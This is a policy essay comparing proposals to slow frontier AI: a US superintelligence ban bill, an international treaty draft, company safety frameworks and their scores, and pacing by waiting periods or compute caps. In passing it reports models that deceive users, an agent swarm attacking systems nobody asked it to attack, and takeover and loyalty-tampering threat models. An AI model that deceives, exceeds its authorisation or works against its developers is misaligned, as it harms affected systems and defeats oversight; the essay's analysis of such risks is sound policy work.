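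Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence. The press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty".

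The bill would also pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had issued safety rules. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the department's secretary would adjust each year. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. Read literally, this would stop a company from retraining a released model to fix a safety flaw. After the pause, developers would submit plans to the department before starting work and get its approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

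Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress. The Senate version, S. 5493, went to the Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee, and the House version, H.R. 10538, to the Oversight and Government Reform Committee.

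Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterms, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors, asked the party to make the bill's measures a priority from the first day. Landes reported in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that both versions were still in committee in late November. They will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. President Trump could veto any bill that passes. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence."

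### Defining something that does not exist

Gizmodo called superintelligence "a nebulous term without a clear-cut definition", and the bill's sponsors changed their definition within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill as introduced covers only systems that exceed human abilities across most domains. A model that equals a competent professional at most office work might meet the first definition but not the second. Neither definition makes clear whether the comparison is with an average adult or with the best specialist in each field, and that choice could greatly change which systems are covered.

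In practice, the limit therefore depends largely on a list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which the bill also prohibits. These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Regulators can test whether a system helps with weapons design. Deception is a much worse criterion, because current models already lie to users and a strict reading might ban products now on sale. The sponsors may intend a looser reading, since the department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

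The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No one could safely test for that, so the treaty instead treats any unauthorized development that breaks its compute limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. This makes the vague definition much less of a problem. The payload and range limits of the Missile Technology Control Regime work in much the same way. But the weight of a simple warhead has stayed about the same for decades, while the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, so the compute limits need frequent revision to keep covering equally dangerous models.

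### What a ban would give up

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called a ban "a profound mistake". ITIF (2026) argues that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

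Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI, and he also expects AI to bring medical breakthroughs. The treaty would keep existing models running and allow specialized ones. Its exceptions would let a medical developer exceed the ceiling if the purpose justified it, which adds a test of need to a limit based on danger. The dispute is then over whether specialized models can deliver most of what Amodei expects from general ones. Nobody has shown that they can, and Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement gives up beneficial capabilities.

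The drawbacks of a halt grow with its length, which Scher and colleagues say might be decades. They would lift the restrictions after researchers had spent years building a record of solving alignment problems. But researchers could build that record only on models below the ceiling, and Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear above it. A long halt could give governments better theory and better tools for inspecting models, but at some point they would still have to let someone build a model above the ceiling without direct evidence of how such models behave.

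### China and the order of moves

Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first, that AI's benefits are great and that safe development is possible. He holds that the risk is not fixed and that careful training, testing and safeguards can make it very small. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei mostly asserts this rather than arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate for future systems.

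The argument about authoritarian states is harder to dismiss, and the treaty proposal accepts much of it. The proposal estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. It also concedes that the United States would lose its lead under the agreement. A Chinese inspector could refuse permission for a medium-sized training run in California. In return, an American inspector could do the same in China, and neither country could exceed the ceiling without the other's consent. Amodei's objection therefore applies mainly to a pause by one country. The Sanders and Casar bill would begin with such a pause, while directing the government to seek international agreements.

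Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, defends that order in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate, with the treaty by Scher and colleagues as one possible model. If the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race no matter what, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down.

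This plan answers the objection that a pause would hand the lead to China, since the United States would start again if China refused a deal. But a six-month lead would probably run out before a treaty could be negotiated and put into effect. The START treaty on nuclear arms took nine years of intermittent negotiation, and under the draft by Scher and colleagues, finding and moving chips would take up the first 120 days after entry into force. The lead would last long enough only if both governments wanted an agreement far more urgently than the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War.

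Scher and colleagues recognize that the political will is missing, so they propose building up to the full treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. They believe leaders would act if they understood the danger. Events in September gave little encouragement. In the week Xi Jinping visited Washington, Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence "wins" and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot".

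A treaty might also strengthen governments at home, because officials would track chips, monitor training and question researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers. They think the present course is worse, since if a company built an obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it. That comparison depends on superintelligence being close. If it is decades away, the surveillance would begin long before the danger it was meant to prevent.

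## The case for one framework covering development and deployment

A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted would make a dangerous ability a reason to stop building. Most frontier developers treat it first as a reason to add safeguards. They start from the ways a model could cause harm. A customer might get its help with a weapon, a thief might copy its weights, an employee might misuse it, or the model might act against its developers. Refusals and monitoring can stop a customer, but a thief who has the weights can strip out the refusals, so only strong security helps against theft. Two models with the same abilities can therefore pose very different risks depending on their safeguards, and a limit on ability alone treats them alike.

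Limiting a model's abilities also gives up their benefits. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the biology skills that help a model advance drug discovery are closely related to those that would help someone make a biological weapon. With good enough safeguards, a developer could allow drug research and block weapons work. Amodei makes a similar argument about defense. He expects capable models to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

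The case for one framework depends on someone being able to tell whether the safeguards are good enough, and advocates of a fixed limit doubt that anyone can.

### A threshold and then a judgment

The Forum says its members apply this reasoning in two steps. A developer first tests whether a model has crossed an "enabling capability threshold", meaning that it could make extreme harm possible if the company released it without further safeguards. One of Meta's examples is "PhD level proficiency in biology". If the model has crossed the threshold, the developer adds safeguards and then judges whether it can acceptably deploy the model or train it further, considering the model's abilities, how well the safeguards are likely to work and how well society could cope if they failed.

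People in the field call such promises if-then commitments. The Forum sees timing as their main advantage, because companies do not pay for heavy protection around weak models and have a definite point at which to act as models get stronger. A company may have to stop, but only if its safeguards fail the second step, and it can start again once they improve, whereas a fixed ceiling would apply however good the safeguards were.

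The second step needs a baseline against which to measure risk. A company can use a fixed baseline, such as the risks that existed in 2023, or count only the risk its model adds to what other models and tools already pose. The Forum thinks a fixed baseline is clearer but could handicap a careful developer whose rivals use weaker safeguards. Counting only the added risk can lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep". If ten companies each in turn add slightly less than the permitted increase, all ten comply with the rule, but the total risk rises by nearly ten times the limit.

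Most of the Forum's members make some allowance for what their rivals do. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if another company has released a similar model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, then publicly acknowledge the change and remain more protective than the other company. Meta counts only outcomes that nobody could already achieve with existing tools, including other companies' models.

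### What stops a release and what stops training

According to METR's comparison of company policies, a company may promise to halt deployment if dangerous abilities emerge before the safeguards for them are ready, and to halt development if it cannot put adequate protection in place. Companies draw the line between the two differently.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets requirements for both development and deployment according to how capable the model is. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the Critical level, it also requires sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

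According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either discover unknown software flaws in secure systems by itself, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds to the test for software flaws that the model, with the right tools and access, must also be able to develop ways to exploit them "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each ...". Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level, and OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. The definition is fairly concrete by the standards of these documents, though people could still disagree about how many systems are "many" and which are "well-protected".

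Under its Frontier AI Safety Framework, G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, restricts a model's release if it cannot achieve the deployment measures for that model's level of ability, and pauses further development if it cannot achieve the security measures. Suppose the company training Heron followed this rule. If it guarded the weights well but Heron's refusals were poor, it could train Heron past 25 percent but could not sell it. If its security were poor, it would have to stop training, however good the refusals were.

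Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) has a similar rule with more exceptions. It sets "Critical Capability Levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. When a model reaches a level for misuse, Google has to make the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model outside the company, but not before using it internally or developing it further. Further development depends only on how well Google protects the weights. For the misuse levels, the framework recommends security that can withstand insiders and well-resourced groups other than governments. It recommends much stronger security for a model that could replace any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost.

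The exceptions weaken this gate. Google can decide that its security is adequate if it matches what other companies apply to similar models, or if the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. If all the leading companies protected their weights badly, Google could continue training under its own rules.

Google has also tried to deal with companies using one model to build the next. Once a model has substantially accelerated AI progress, Google requires safeguards and a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before high-risk internal uses, including automating AI research. It still requires only security measures for training the model further.

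A single framework can treat development and deployment differently. G42 and Google use the same capability thresholds for both but attach different conditions to each. The main difference between them and advocates of a separate limit on development is that they let development resume at any capability level once security is good enough.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause AI development, and has since withdrawn it. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, with stricter protections for more dangerous models. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures.

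The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that Anthropic kept its promise to pause in the policy through three revisions while loosening other rules. In October 2024 it extended the maximum gap between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It also decided that a model able to copy itself and adapt without human help would require more testing, but would no longer automatically require stricter safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it was building models at the level below. In May 2025 it narrowed ASL-3, its stricter security standard, to exclude sophisticated insiders. By then, the promise to pause also had an exception that let Anthropic lower its own requirements if a rival was about to reach a dangerous ability without equivalent safeguards.

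In February 2026, Version 3.0 removed Anthropic's commitment to pause regardless of what other companies do. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

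The company now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two can differ greatly. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, it recommends that developers be able to stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing or misusing the models. The company itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats.

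Anthropic still has two commitments to delay development, both for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, for as long as it believes its lead is significant. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. Neither commitment applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic's own reasoning implies that this situation is likely, and it is when a pause would set the company back the most. In April 2026 the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

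Reactions to the rewrite were mixed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concluded that being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments the company would not follow in practice, but raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited the company with admitting in advance that it would not keep the commitments. But he considers the change a broken promise that people had relied on, and thinks it will make coordination between companies and governments harder.

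Nine months later, Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that the company did so to let safety and security measures keep up with development. Amodei presented the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The episode shows that a company can hold back without a rule forcing it to, but outsiders could not predict when it would do so and cannot tell what would make it continue.

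### How the frameworks score

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at the 2024 summit in South Korea to publish one and had done so. Six other companies had made the promise but not kept it. The researchers, most of them at SaferAI, adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, grouped them into four equally weighted areas, and scored each company from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

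| Company | Identifying risks | Analyzing risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
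| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median of 18. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, since the older industries had decades to develop their practices.

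One criterion is whether a company has a clear policy of halting development until its safeguards are good enough. Four companies tied for the highest score, 50 percent, and the other eight got 25 percent or less. OpenAI promised to halt development at the Critical level but did not address withdrawing a model already in use. Meta promised to stop, but only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the promise might lapse once a rival had an equally dangerous model. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

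The safeguard scores bear more directly on the case for a single framework, because the second step depends on judging safeguards. No company gave a measurable standard for its release safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model past its refusals). ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly criticizes OpenAI's 2025 revision for generally leaving out how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. Companies described security better, with a top score of 74 percent against 40 percent for release safeguards, probably because they could borrow from ordinary cybersecurity. This favors G42's and Google's choice to make further development depend on security, although xAI and Naver scored zero on security measures.

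The weakest safeguards, with a median score of 6 percent, were those meant to stop a model from acting against its developers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI mostly described research they meant to do, or how a safe model ought to behave. Scher and colleagues worry most about this danger, and security against theft does little to reduce it. The companies have not yet shown that safeguards against it can replace a limit on capabilities.

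Stelling and colleagues scored documents rather than conduct, so they may have underrated companies that do more than they publish and overrated those that do less. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the documentation it had promised. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, when the company still promised to pause, and the current version would probably score lower on that criterion.

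### Rewriting the rules

Critics object that a company that writes its own thresholds can rewrite them when they become inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues found some evidence for this. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded those for cyberattacks, and the final framework in August left them out. Google had defined one of its thresholds as AI that substantially speeds up AI progress, giving double the pace of 2020 to 2024 as an example. In version 3.0 it replaced those figures with "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and the researchers found no clear justification for the change. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

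The companies reply that nobody could have written good rules in 2023, before the dangerous models existed. The best evidence for this is Anthropic's first year. The company had promised a safety margin, so that its tests would give warning well before a model six times larger reached a dangerous level, but it found that its methods could not measure such a margin with confidence. Its three-month deadline also pushed staff to test often rather than well. Anthropic (2026) still publishes its 2024 review of the cases in which it fell short, including one where it finished testing three days late and another where the testers left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Governments face the same difficulty, as the compute threshold in California's vetoed bill showed.

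This reply is convincing for tests and definitions, where a company learns by using them, but it does much less to justify dropping a promise to pause. Anthropic concluded that other companies would not pause, not that pausing fails to reduce the danger from its own models. A law binding every company could solve that cooperation problem. Anthropic comes close to saying this itself when it writes that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough.

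The law addresses only a small part of this problem. California now requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. Since the company decides what its framework contains, the fines may give it a reason to promise less. Companies could also do more to explain changes to their rules. Stelling and colleagues recommend publishing a log of changes with the reasons for them, and they credit Anthropic with explaining its February rewrite at length. But Anthropic's own board approved that rewrite, and the outside review the company commissions each year checks whether it followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were sound.

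Anthropic is also reconsidering how much a framework built around individual models can do. In a roadmap dated October 19, 2026, it suggested that policies against deploying dangerous models may also need to address how fast development proceeds. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company treats the speed of research separately from the safeguards on any particular model.

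## The case for limiting speed instead of capability

Rules that attach conditions to each model work best when building a model and using it are separate activities. Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier, has tested it thoroughly and guards its weights well. On the day training ends, the staff start using thousands of copies to design experiments and write code for the successor. The company has released nothing and crossed no threshold, but it finishes the successor in four months, compared with eight for Heron. The model after that may take even less time to build, so testers and safety researchers would get less time with each generation.

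Some people therefore want to regulate the rate of progress. In summer 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to an analysis on the economics blog Noahpinion, the letter implies three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and an option to slow down is a good remedy. Someone could agree that full automation would be dangerous and still prefer a ban to an option to slow down.

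Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes pacing from a pause. A pause halts progress and lets it resume later, perhaps in worse conditions. Pacing means moving faster when security is good and slower when institutions cannot keep up. Leicht adds that nobody has settled what pacing would involve in practice.

### Amodei's two essays

In the September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better behaved swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

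Amodei thinks the slowdown others proposed in 2023 made little sense at the time because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that year were not capable of significant deception or hacking, so researchers could have learned little from them about more dangerous systems. Current models do misbehave in these ways, and researchers can study them. Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The same reasoning counts against a low ceiling like the one Scher and colleagues propose.

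The essay proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support. Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

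On November 30 Amodei followed with an outline for legislation. The Spanish-language technology site Diario TI summarises its five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
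- Outside evaluators would have roughly the access of an employee, as supervisors do in some banks.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait.
- Regulators would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. An agency such as CAISSI, which already tests models for the US government, would set the thresholds.

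Amodei uses the waiting period to draw a line on a continuum of AI involvement in AI development. Companies have for years used AI to filter data and make their chips' calculations more efficient, which worries almost nobody. At the other extreme is full recursive self-improvement, in which no human understands the process. A regulator would struggle to decide how much AI assistance is too much, but can easily count the days since a model finished training.

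The fifth principle limits speed only indirectly. Companies could train as fast as they liked if safety research went well, but would have to stop at the threshold if it stalled. In effect, the principle would turn the companies' own if-then commitments into law and let an outside agency judge whether companies have met them. Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds, so nobody can yet estimate how much the principle would slow companies down.

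OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made a similar proposal a week earlier. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, developers would agree not to cross certain limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. Since perplexity barely distinguishes GPT-4o from the more capable o3, the "other measurements" Pachocki mentions would matter a great deal.

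Anthropic may not push hard for its chief executive's outline. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, but Diario TI notes that a draft bill from Anthropic, reported in October, would have overridden state laws. Charlie Bullock of LawAI argued that the company is lobbying for minimal oversight.

### What Anthropic did without a law

Anthropic adopted a shorter waiting period of its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, staff may use it for alignment, security and other safety work, but not for research meant to make future models more capable. In Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, Amodei argues that even a limited delay keeps a new model from immediately contributing to the next generation, and says the company may lengthen the delay.

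Anthropic has delayed its next pretraining run from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others will follow. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and built tightly restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal.

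Amodei describes these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and admits that 14 days is far less than the law should require. The gap is mainly due to competition, which also led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains that a company that holds back for a week gives its rivals a week to release something better and win over its customers, investors and researchers. A law that bound every American company would remove most of that disadvantage, but not the part due to Chinese competition.

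### Limiting the computing power used for research

The AI Futures Project would rather limit what goes into research than wait for models to pass thresholds. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable. The cap would cover experiments on new algorithms, data generation, training and the AI agents that help with any of these.

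AI Futures Project's example company spends 64 percent of its computing power on capabilities research, 19 percent on serving customers, 4 percent on classifiers that watch for misuse and 4 percent on other research. After the change, capabilities research gets 19 percent, customers 51 percent, and the classifiers and other research 11 percent each. The company gives up much of its capabilities research but can earn more from the models it already has. *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier proposal from the group, went further. It suggested reserving 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving 5 percent for everything else.

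The group also considered waiting periods much longer than Amodei's. One version would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Companies would keep their computing power and their researchers would keep working, but always with somewhat outdated tools. The lost output depends on how fast the tools are improving. If the newest model makes researchers 1.5 times as productive and the older one 1.4 times, holding back the newest model reduces their output by about 7 percent. If the figures were 10 times and 4 times, the same wait would reduce it by 60 percent.

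A waiting period therefore has little effect now, but would have much more if AI began to improve itself rapidly. The group sees this as a political advantage, because people who doubt that rapid self-improvement will happen lose little by accepting the rule. The public would probably also get new models before companies used them for their own research, which would give people outside the companies time to notice problems.

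A cap on computing power slows research from the first day. In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judged caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and a combination of the two best. They were responding to Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, who prefers to block internal deployment. Elifland and romeo thought the choice was close enough that, if one rule is much more feasible, advocates should push for that one.

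### How much time each measure buys

Lifland used the project's forecasting model to estimate the effect of Amodei's proposals. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how the model works. The model tracks how well AI can do AI research, because each improvement speeds up work on the next.

In the first stage, AI takes over coding. The forecasters estimate when this happens by extrapolating a trend, originally the length of the coding tasks AI can complete. They then adjust for slower growth in computing power and for the help AI already gives researchers. By mid-2026 they relied more on estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. In the second stage, AI matches the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and interpreting the results. AI research is then fully automated.

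Good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, but AI also gets better at finding them. If AI improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty, each doubling of its ability takes less time than the last, and the result is an "intelligence explosion". Otherwise, progress fades until companies get more computing power. The forecasters run many simulations with different assumptions and report the median.

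| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
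| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| Cap of 15 percent on research computing | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

The figures for the longer waiting period assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The figures for the 14-day wait assume that Anthropic maintains it throughout the period of rapid progress. The pretraining delay has so little effect because research continues in the meantime, and the company can use whatever it learns when the run starts. Lifland thinks the true effect is slightly larger than the forecast.

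The waiting periods fall well short of Amodei's own standard of a year or two, and only the cap reaches its lower end. Larsen and Dean think even a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place, such as an international agreement.

Lifland warns that the estimates for the longer waiting period have "high uncertainty". Only some of the numbers in the forecasting model come from data, and its creators call the rest "intuitive guesses". Between April and December 2025, they pushed their median date for fully automated coding roughly three to five years later, mostly because they had improved their method. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, wrote that he trusted the model less to predict how fast AI would improve after that point than to predict when that point would come. The estimated delays depend heavily on the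 period after it.

Fourteen days will achieve much less than 60 to 90 under almost any assumptions. The table's ranking of caps against waiting periods is less certain, because a waiting period matters more the faster AI improves itself.

By contrast, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that better algorithms come from experiments, and that the computing power available for experiments sets the pace. If growth in that computing power halves, so does growth in the length of tasks that AI can do. Under this assumption, a waiting period would delay nothing, because it takes away AI labor but leaves computing power alone. The assumption also rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. METR's finding that AI's help with research accounts for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration is evidence against the assumption.

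There is also some evidence that caps might do less than Larsen and Dean expect. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated the computing power behind 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading models, and concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow such progress dramatically. But Barnett measured each improvement separately, whereas Larsen and Dean would limit a company's total computing power for research. Under that limit, a company could still make many discoveries that each need little computing power, but it would have to choose among them. The computing power needed for the more demanding improvements has been doubling each year, so a cap might become more effective over time.

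### The American lead

How much time the United States can lose without giving up its lead depends on how far behind China is. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates the gap at six to seven months, or 13 to 14 if Chinese companies could not follow American ones closely. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, and may steal secrets. If American progress slowed, they would have less to copy.

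A waiting period might delay American companies by two months, which is less than their current lead over Chinese developers. A cap that delayed them by a year would erase that lead unless Chinese progress also slowed. The AI Futures Project expects that it would, and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. The case for a strict cap without a treaty therefore depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American progress, which nobody will know for certain until American companies slow down.

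### The dispute over safety cases

In August the AI Futures Project thought a regime like the one in Amodei's fifth principle would be ideal if governments could run it well. Independent assessors would estimate the risk from each company's work over the coming period, and the government would set a maximum.

In the group's example, racing through the 18 months after AI automates coding carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and a good regime could reduce this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three companies, that means allowing each a risk of about 1 percent a month. If the companies' risks are independent, the chance of at least one takeover over the 18 months is 42 percent. The group thought companies might find this limit extremely difficult to meet, even though it is far looser than anything a regulator of aircraft or power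 plants would accept.

A risk limit has two advantages over a fixed cap. A cap gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, but extra time is more useful later, when the danger is greater and models can help with safety research. A risk limit also gives companies a reason to take precautions unrelated to speed. If a company caught its model trying to make the next model loyal to it, the company would have reason under a risk limit to withdraw the model at once and fix the problem, while a cap would only slow the work down.

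By December the group had decided that pacing by safety case was not the right approach "right now". One reason is Westover and Sheffield's doubt about judging how dangerous a model will be. The group also expects companies to press assessors to accept their arguments. A government could use a judgment about risk to punish a company it disliked, which is much harder with a cap that applies equally to all companies. An auditor can find computing power that a company has used for the wrong thing, but would have trouble proving that an assessor's opinion was biased.

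Lifland still supports giving the government power to block releases, training and internal use, even though that would require the same contested judgments, because the alternative is to trust the companies. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which rules should apply until the science of assessing risk improves. Amodei would rely on thresholds and judgment from the start, while Lifland and his colleagues would start with something auditors can count. Their approach is better if assessors are as unreliable as they fear, but it would also slow down companies whose work is safe.

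The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes a compromise that would not limit speed until a particular danger appears. It would identify the kinds of automated AI research most likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would offer it incentives to move people and computing power into other work, such as serving users and building applications.

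### Checking a private delay

Anthropic's measures are hard to verify. The newsletter Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November start date for pretraining or will see the actual one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. There is some evidence that the delay is real. In a securities filing on October 26, the company told investors that it had recently put off pretraining "for more than a month". False statements in a filing carry legal risk, so *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that something moved. The filing presented the delay as a business risk, five weeks before Amodei presented it as a safety measure.

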